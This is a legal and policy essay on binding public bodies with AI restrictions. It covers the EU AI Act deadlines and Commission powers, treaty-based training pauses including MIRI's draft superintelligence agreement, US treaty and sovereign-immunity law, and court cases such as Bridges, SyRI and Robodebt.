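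The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent regulator, can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other violations. The money goes back into the EU's budget, and a fine must not prevent the institution from doing its work, so it is mainly a public reprimand. The European Parliament and Council kept this arrangement in 2026, when they gave the Commission's AI Office more power over companies' AI systems.

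### Deadlines after the 2026 amendments

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on abuse material and non-consensual sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in fields such as benefits and policing |
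| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as benefits and policing were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The parliament's researchers have since updated this timeline.

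If a provider puts a benefits system on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the public authorities that use it have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The extra time covers every copy of the system, so an office could buy a new copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030. This gives agencies a reason to choose older software over new.

Public bodies eventually face stricter requirements than private ones. A private employer that uses an old system to sort job applications may never have to comply if the design stays the same, but a public authority must comply by 2030 regardless. The EU has until the end of 2030 to make its own large border and police databases comply. This extra time does not apply to the bans.

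Police need an impact assessment before they use live face recognition, but because of the postponement, the article that describes the assessment does not apply until December 2027. The safer reading is that police already need one, because the ban itself makes the assessment a condition of using the system.

Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the amendments in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She considers the duties for high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU mostly postponed them instead of reducing them. Her second point is fair for the duties discussed here, which the amendments delayed much more than they changed. But the delay leaves people whose benefits or asylum claims depend on these systems without most of the Act's safeguards for at least another year.

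### Whether the Commission can stop a training run

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, including the frontier models of American companies. If it is concerned about a model, it can demand information, test the model and discuss the problem with the provider. It can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it means taking back or disabling copies that customers already have. A recall would achieve little if the provider had published the weights, because anybody could have kept a copy. A provider that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

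The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The main exception is the duty to notify the Commission of training runs that use more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new act of parliament, as Pistillo and Villalobos noted, but a lower threshold would only produce more notifications.

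The Commission could argue that reducing the risk of a model already on the market sometimes requires stopping its further training. The argument is plausible for an update to the same model but much less so for a new one. In practice, the Commission's strongest threat is to keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people. Exclusion would matter to a large American developer, but not to one that never meant to offer its model in Europe.

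A member state might try to require its own licence for AI training. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless the Act allows it. A government could reply that the Act does not regulate training, so member states can set their own rules. The EU's courts have not settled the question. A company would have a reasonable chance of defeating a national licence based on general AI risks, but a government would have a stronger case if it restricted training to protect national security.

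### Models that a state builds itself

A public body that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others can be a provider under the Act, even if it charges nothing. Spain's government paid for the ALIA models, which the public Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained and published. The largest has 40 billion parameters, and the centre trained it on about 9 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²), or roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the European threshold. A Spanish model trained with five times as many operations would bring the same safety duties as one from OpenAI.

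The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a public body only if it supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity". Publishing a model for businesses to build on probably counts as commercial activity, but training one purely for scientific research does not. A ministry that kept a model for its own work would probably avoid these duties. But if it used the model to assess asylum claims, the resulting system would be high-risk and the ministry would be its provider.

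A member state's power to decide on fines for public bodies may not protect one that provides a general-purpose model. That power appears in the article on fines by national authorities, and the article on the Commission's fines for general-purpose models has no equivalent. A public research centre with almost no turnover could therefore, in theory, be fined up to €15 million, though the Commission might be reluctant to fine a body that a member state would have to rescue.

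The Act's exclusion for military and security purposes mentions only AI "systems", while its exclusions for research mention both systems and models. Read literally, the Act might therefore cover a general-purpose model that a company sold only to an army. A court would probably reject that reading, because the same article says the Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security.

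To require a licence for AI training, the EU's legislature would have to amend the Act or pass a new law. It would probably rely on its power to harmonise rules for the internal market. In 2004 the Court of Justice allowed it to use that power even to ban the sale of a type of oral tobacco. Existing definitions would make it easy to include universities and civilian ministries in the licensing requirement.

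Armies would be harder to include, but Article 4(2) does not exclude them entirely. In 2021 the Court held that EU limits on working hours can protect soldiers on ordinary guard duty, though not during military operations. Under the reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net*, an EU licence could probably cover a private company that trained a model for an army. It would be much less likely to cover a training run that the army carried out on its own computers.

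## Whether a treaty can bind governments to a training pause

The European Union can regulate Spain's public supercomputing centre because Spain agreed by treaty to follow EU law. No outside legislature has similar power over the United States or China. The US government can make a training run by the Chinese army slower and more expensive by withholding chips, but it cannot legally oblige the army to stop unless China agrees. The UN Security Council can give countries orders, but its power also comes from a treaty, the UN Charter, and the United States and China can each veto an order.

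A treaty does not bind countries that stay out of it, and most treaties let members leave. But while a country is a member, it is responsible for the actions of its whole government, and it cannot excuse a breach by citing its own laws. If the United States joined a training pause and a state university in Texas ignored it, the United States would be in breach even if the federal government had no legal power to stop the university.

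### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, shows that a treaty can bind armed forces without a national security exemption. Each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies to do so. The US army finished destroying its stockpile of more than 27,000 tonnes in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

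Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment, but the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Members have apparently never used this power. Congress also weakened it in the 1998 act implementing the treaty by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Such a refusal would be legal in the United States but could still breach the treaty.

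Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but the treaty organisation's investigators found that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect Syria.

A training pause would be harder to negotiate and to check than a ban on chemical weapons. Many armies had come to see chemical weapons as having little military use, but they don't see AI that way. A finished model is also easier to hide than a stockpile of nerve agent, because an official can copy it onto a few disks.

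### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party to the treaty can either apply its rules or address the risks in some other way.

The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, an exemption much like the one in the EU's AI Act. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it hardly affects training. Members must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest the convention comes to requiring a pause,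 and a government can comply by considering the question and deciding against either measure.

The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and that Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21. Signing alone does not make a country a party to the convention. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the organisation. In mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gave no date for the convention's entry into force.

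### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation treaties. A longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

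Under the draft treaty, each government promises not to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ operations and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The first promise covers armies and national laboratories whether or not they count as "persons". Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

These limits are very low for a modern government computer. At the speed assumed earlier, Argonne's Solstice would pass 10²² operations in under two minutes and 10²⁴ in about three hours. An inspector who visited once a month could miss a banned run, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need two years to reach the banned level.

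The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at military and other sites that matter to national security. The commentary acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but says that somebody must still verify what their chips are doing, and that the chips must stay switched off if nobody can. That rule is logical, but it would be hard to get a defence department to accept it. Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring devices built into chips may be two to five years away, so until then armed forces might have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and leaving their data centres idle.

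The draft's procedure for inspecting suspected secret sites is weaker than the one for chemical weapons. The host must open the site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council unanimously approves the inspection. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely on spying and protected whistleblowers to fill some of this gap.

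The council can respond to a breach by calling for sanctions or requiring a country to give up chips, but this also needs unanimity. The main deterrent is a clause that lets any member act alone on credible evidence. As a last resort, that member may sabotage or bomb another country's AI hardware, even if that country never joined the treaty.

A treaty probably cannot authorise such attacks. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter also prevails over other treaties that conflict with it. Members have arguably consented to the risk in advance, but countries outside the treaty have not. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, though they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable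 measures" to enforce it.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the chemical weapons treaty. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving to train a model would probably refuse, but the other members would at least have been warned.

### Turning the treaty into US law

The president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it often does for trade deals.

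A president can also make some agreements alone. The president could promise China that the army and the national laboratories would not start large training runs, since both take presidential orders. But a 1961 arms control statute is meant to stop the government from accepting militarily significant limits on its forces or "armaments" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a trained model is an armament is debatable. An agreement made by the president alone would also give the government no new power over companies.

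Even a treaty with the Senate's consent might not give it that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row, relied on an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling him and 50 other Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. The ruling required American courts to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

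The Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the ruling, but held that a treaty is enforceable in American courts only if it was meant to take effect directly or if Congress has passed a law to implement it. It also held that the president could not make that law himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach.

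MIRI's draft has the same limitation, because its main clause commits each government to ban large training runs and does not itself address developers. If the Senate approved the treaty and Congress did nothing more, the president could still stop a run at a national laboratory, but a company in Texas or the University of Texas could continue training.

Congress would also have to provide for later changes to the treaty. The draft lets its technical body lower the training limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, made after the United States had joined. If the technical body cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, American companies could therefore keep to the old limit unless Congress had told an agency to adopt such changes.

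### How courts read a law that implements a treaty

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows the danger of vague drafting. After learning that her husband had made her friend pregnant, Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and door handle at least 24 times, causing one minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged her under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which forbids "any person" to use a chemical weapon and defines toxic chemicals very broadly.

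In Bond v. United States, all nine justices ruled for Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. The other three thought the chemical weapons law plainly covered her, but that Congress had no power to pass such a broad law. The majority did not reconsider a 1920 precedent that lets Congress implement a treaty with laws it could not otherwise pass. Congress would probably not need that precedent to regulate AI training, since it can already regulate training as commerce.

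A law against "dangerous AI activities", a phrase from MIRI's draft, would invite a similarly narrow reading if prosecutors used it against a student who modified a small model, so a numerical limit would be safer. The chemical weapons act is also an incomplete model for a law that covers public bodies, because its definition of "person" includes states and their subdivisions but does not list federal agencies.

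### Who can take the United States out

The Constitution does not specify how the United States leaves a treaty. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Presidents have acted alone ever since. In 2020 President Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. The Justice Department considered the requirement unconstitutional. Congress has since barred the president from leaving NATO unless Congress or two-thirds of the Senate approves, but no court has tested that law.

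A president who withdrew from a training pause treaty could not repeal the statute that implemented it. Companies would still have to pause training unless Congress had written the statute to apply only while the treaty was in force. If only the treaty and a presidential order restrained the army, it could resume training AI models once the notice period for withdrawal ended. Congress could prevent that by naming the army in the statute.

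### What governments agreed in late 2026

No government has accepted a training pause in the recent talks. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to handle AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

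The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. An oral promise can bind a country, as an international court held in 1933 in a dispute over Greenland, but only if the speaker intends a legal commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Even if it is binding, it covers the use of AI and not training.

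On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A secretary-general has no power to impose such a framework.

The Paris Call of 9 November has a published text, in which signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. This promise requires little in a country without such standards. Developers also promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training, so they must be able to stop a training run, but the Call does not oblige them to stop one. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

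The Call is not a treaty. Companies signed it alongside governments, and it has no procedure for ratification. Its official copies also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and leaves "verification" out of the urgent priorities. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and includes it. Neither list includes the United States or China. The governments that signed made their specific promises as "policy makers", not as developers, so it is unclear whether the shutdown promise covers models they train themselves.

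## Enforcing a restriction against a public body

Nobody can enforce the Paris Call in court. A statute can be enforceable, but anyone who sues a government under one must overcome several rules that would not protect a company.

Suppose Congress forbids federal agencies to use live face recognition on the public, but an agency in the Department of Homeland Security keeps using it outside a federal building in Chicago. The system mistakes a woman who works next door for someone else, and the agency's officers handcuff her and release her after an hour. She wants the scanning to stop and wants compensation.

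### Sovereign immunity and its waivers

American courts inherited sovereign immunity from English law, under which nobody could sue the king in his own courts. Today nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented in a statute, and judges interpret ambiguous wording in the government's favour.

Congress broadly consented to suits against the federal government in 1976, when it amended the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Under the U.S. Code's *Right of review* (2022), immunity no longer blocks a suit against a federal agency or official "seeking relief other than money damages". The consent also covers claims based on another law, such as the Constitution, according to *The Availability of Judicial Review of Administrative Action*. The Chicago woman can therefore ask a judge to order the agency to stop. She could not use the APA to sue the president, whom the Supreme Court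 does not count as an agency, or an army unit that used a similar system on a battlefield, because the act excludes military authority in the field in wartime.

Compensation is harder to get. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim money for some wrongs by federal employees, including false arrest by law enforcement officers. In 2025 the Supreme Court revived a claim under the act by an Atlanta family whose house the FBI had raided by mistake. But liability under the act depends on state law on wrongs such as false imprisonment, so the woman might get compensation for being handcuffed but probably not for the illegal scan.

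Congress could add a right to damages for the scan, but it would have to expressly allow suits against the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets people sue any "person" who wiretaps them illegally. In 2010 a federal judge awarded two lawyers $20,400 each under that provision, after finding that the government had tapped their calls without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award in 2012 because Congress had not clearly consented to such claims against the United States.

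### Why the ban has to be in a statute

If the president had imposed the ban by executive order, the woman would probably lose at once, because such orders, like Executive Order 14409, usually include a clause stating that they create no right outsiders can enforce. The budget office's rules on high-impact AI would not help her either. But an agency can make a presidential instruction enforceable by turning it into a formal regulation, because courts hold an agency to its own regulations until it repeals them.

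Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people can generally sue a federal agency for violating a statute, even one that doesn't mention lawsuits, if the violation harms them and the statute arguably protects their interests. A legislature can bar private suits, however, as Texas did when it let only the attorney general enforce its AI act.

### A concrete personal injury

Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a judge can remedy. The hour in handcuffs is such an injury, but an order to stop scanning would not undo it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court would not let him seek an order against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. The Chicago woman is in a better position, since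 she walks past the cameras every working day.

The agency would answer that scanning her face does no harm if the system deletes the scan at once. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to somebody else could claim damages for this. But the Court also said that an intrusion on privacy can be a concrete injury, and the Ninth Circuit had held in 2019 that Facebook caused such an injury if it made templates of people's faces without consent. The woman would probably have standing, while somebody in Denver who merely disliked the cameras would not.

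Outsiders would find a training pause much harder to enforce than a ban on face recognition, because they would struggle to show a concrete injury. If the Energy Department's own staff started an unlicensed training run at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, somebody might sue for fear that the finished model would be dangerous. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required the threatened harm to be "certainly impending". The Commerce Department could not sue either, if the Justice Department is right that two agencies under one president are not real opponents. There might therefore be nobody who could ask a judge to stop the run, even if it were plainly illegal.

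### Stopping an agency and making it act

Judges are more willing to stop a specific illegal act than to supervise an agency. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups asked a court to make the government protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, holding that a judge can compel only a discrete step that the law requires. A judge could order the Chicago agency to switch off banned cameras or carry out an impact assessment required by statute, but a duty to "manage AI responsibly" would be too vague to enforce.

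The woman could not make a regulator punish the agency, because judges usually cannot review a regulator's decision not to enforce the law. The Supreme Court held this in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), where prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for executions, a purpose the FDA had never approved.

The agency might also switch the cameras off before judgment and argue that nothing remains to decide. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit over the Anthropic export controls once access returned, but the Chicago woman could continue hers. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his case about the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off.

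### Secrecy

The woman also has to prove that the agency scanned her, but the agency holds most of the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the air force refused to give three widows its report on a bomber crash. The families obtained the report about fifty years later and found that it contained very little about secret equipment, though it covered poor maintenance in some detail.

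If a case cannot continue without the secret evidence, the judge may dismiss it. The government would struggle to claim the state secrets privilege for an immigration agency's street cameras, particularly if the officers told the woman about the match. The privilege is a much bigger obstacle for somebody who suspects that an intelligence agency's model has flagged them.

### How far an injunction can reach

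If the woman wins, the court's order may help few other people. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order limiting birthright citizenship, and several judges blocked it for the whole country. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may order only what is needed to give the people who sued complete relief. *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025), by the law firm Weil, identifies two remaining routes to a nationwide order: a class action, or a case in which nothing narrower would give the plaintiffs complete relief.

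Complete relief can still benefit people who did not sue. SCOTUSblog gave the example of an order to end a nuisance, and an order against face recognition would be similar. A camera would have to recognise the woman's face in order to skip it, so the agency would probably have to switch off the cameras on her street, though it could keep scanning people in Denver. If the agency had instead used a banned system to cut her disability benefit, the judge could limit the order to her claim.

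Other claimants would then also have to sue or join a class. Within two weeks of *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. The Court also left open whether the APA lets a judge cancel an agency's policy for everyone. Canceling the policy could matter more than an injunction if the agency had adopted its cameras through a written rule.

### State agencies and cities

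If the Illinois state police ran the cameras, the woman would face the state's immunity from suit, which Congress usually cannot remove. In *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not use its commerce powers to let private people sue states in federal court.

She could sue the head of the state police instead. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), railway shareholders challenged Minnesota's limits on fares and freight charges by suing the state's attorney general, Edward Young. The Court reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law is not acting for the state. This is a fiction, since Young was doing his job, but it lets federal courts order state officials to obey federal law.

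An order under *Ex parte Young* covers only future conduct. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to make Illinois pay benefits it had wrongly withheld. Ten years later it held that federal courts cannot order state officials to follow state law, so anyone who wants to enforce Vermont's face recognition ban against the state police has to go to Vermont's courts.

The federal government can enforce a restriction more easily, because states have no immunity when it sues them. If a federal licensing law covered public bodies, the Justice Department could ask a judge to stop an unlicensed training run at the University of Texas.

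Cities have no sovereign immunity in federal court, and people can sue them for damages when a city policy violates their constitutional rights. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a false face recognition match. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

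### Bridges: police face recognition in Wales

People in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia have won important cases against automated public-sector systems. They used privacy, data protection, equality and benefits law that already bound the public bodies, and none of the cases relied on an AI ban.

South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019 and scanned roughly 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice. He was not on a watchlist, and the system would have deleted his image almost immediately. The British courts still accepted that the scans affected his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, though an American judge might have doubted that he had suffered an injury.

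In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a challenge to police use of live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three grounds. The rules gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe Article 8. And the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required, although the court had seen no clear evidence that it was. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate, because it thought the benefits potentially great and the effect on him minor.

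The Court of Appeal's order only declared that the force had broken the law. It included no injunction or damages, and police could use the technology again under better rules. In 2024, London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy that limits live face recognition to three situations, such as crime hotspots, and specifies who may go on a watchlist. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the system confused him with his brother, challenged the policy with the campaigner Silkie Carlo. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice found the policy clear enough and dismissed their claim. They planned to appeal (Starkey, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, 2026). Two months later, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would use the technology more widely (Digital Journal,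 *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

Bridges's case changed how British police use face recognition but did not stop them from using it. An outright ban would have made it much harder for the police to comply by writing a better policy.

### SyRI: fraud detection in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a legal scheme that let Dutch authorities combine up to 17 categories of personal data to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it only in areas it considered problem districts. Anyone the system flagged could stay on a register for two years without knowing.

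The Dutch government would not disclose the risk model, even to the judges, because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. This secrecy helped the claimants win, though it might have ended the lawsuit in an American national security case. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy, but held that the scheme violated Article 8 because nobody could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants.

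The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. This remedy was much stronger than the one Bridges got, because it removed the legal basis for the whole system. The government did not appeal, but IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* described the immediate effects as limited. Parliament later passed a law on how four existing healthcare and security partnerships may process shared data to fight organised crime and money laundering. It took effect in March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition* reports that the groups that had defeated SyRI called the bill "Super SyRI".

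### Robodebt: automated benefit debts in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used annual tax records to decide whether people had claimed too much in benefits. It divided each person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average was A$500, so the system counted A$500 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits. If she could not prove otherwise, she owed a debt.

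Deanna Amato did not know about her debt of A$2,754 until the government seized her tax refund, because it had sent its letters to an old address. After she sued, officials checked with her employer and bank and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019). The government conceded that benefits law did not allow a debt based only on averaging, and the Federal Court made an order to that effect on 27 November 2019. By then the government had already said it would stop raising such debts.

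The order settled only Amato's case, and a class action dealt with the other claims. The government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reported that the government had repaid A$723.1 million by the end of March 2021. In June 2021, the court approved a settlement under which the government paid another A$112 million in compensation. In June 2026, it approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, after new documents supported a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was.

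Those documents came from a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. In July 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to publish their algorithms so independent experts could examine them.

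An AI ban might have missed both SyRI and Robodebt. The Dutch government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, and Robodebt relied on division by 26. Privacy and benefits laws applied no matter how simple the software was.

### Budget cuts, inspectors general and audits

Robodebt lasted more than four years, although tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. Very few people challenged their debts. Terry Carney, a law professor, said in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 unlawful debts. A legislature that wants a restriction to hold should therefore not rely only on lawsuits by the people the restriction protects.

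Congress can stop funding a system even if no one has proved an injury. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The project closed, but Congress let some of its tools continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that parts had moved to the National Security Agency. A funding ban works better if it describes the forbidden activity and applies to every agency, instead of naming one programme.

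Courts can sometimes enforce a spending ban. In 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Two years later the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who had fully complied with those laws could use the ban to block their prosecutions. But most people an agency scans are not defendants, so they have no prosecution to block. An agency that runs a cheap system on its existing computers may also spend too little for anyone to notice.

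Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can demand their agency's records and report to Congress, but they cannot order the agency to stop anything. In 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general found that three agencies had used commercial phone location data without completing legally required privacy assessments. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to removal. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice required by statute, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

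The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and not the president, found in 2021 that 13 federal agencies did not know which outside face recognition systems their staff used. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used none, but when it asked the employees, it learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. People outside the government could not have sued over those searches because they did not know about them.

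But an audit's reliability depends on the information officials provide. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, while the scheme was paused, and concluded that it complied with the law. The scheme then resumed for more than two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the ombudsman, though it lacked the admissible evidence to refer her to prosecutors. Groves (2025) pointed out that the royal commission heavily criticised both of the ombudsman's Robodebt investigations. The royal commission recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the ombudsman.

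Audits are the best way to discover a violation, and once somebody can prove it, a court order is the best way to stop it. Congress could connect the two by requiring agencies to log every face search and notify each person officers stop because of a match, which would give the Chicago woman the evidence she needs.
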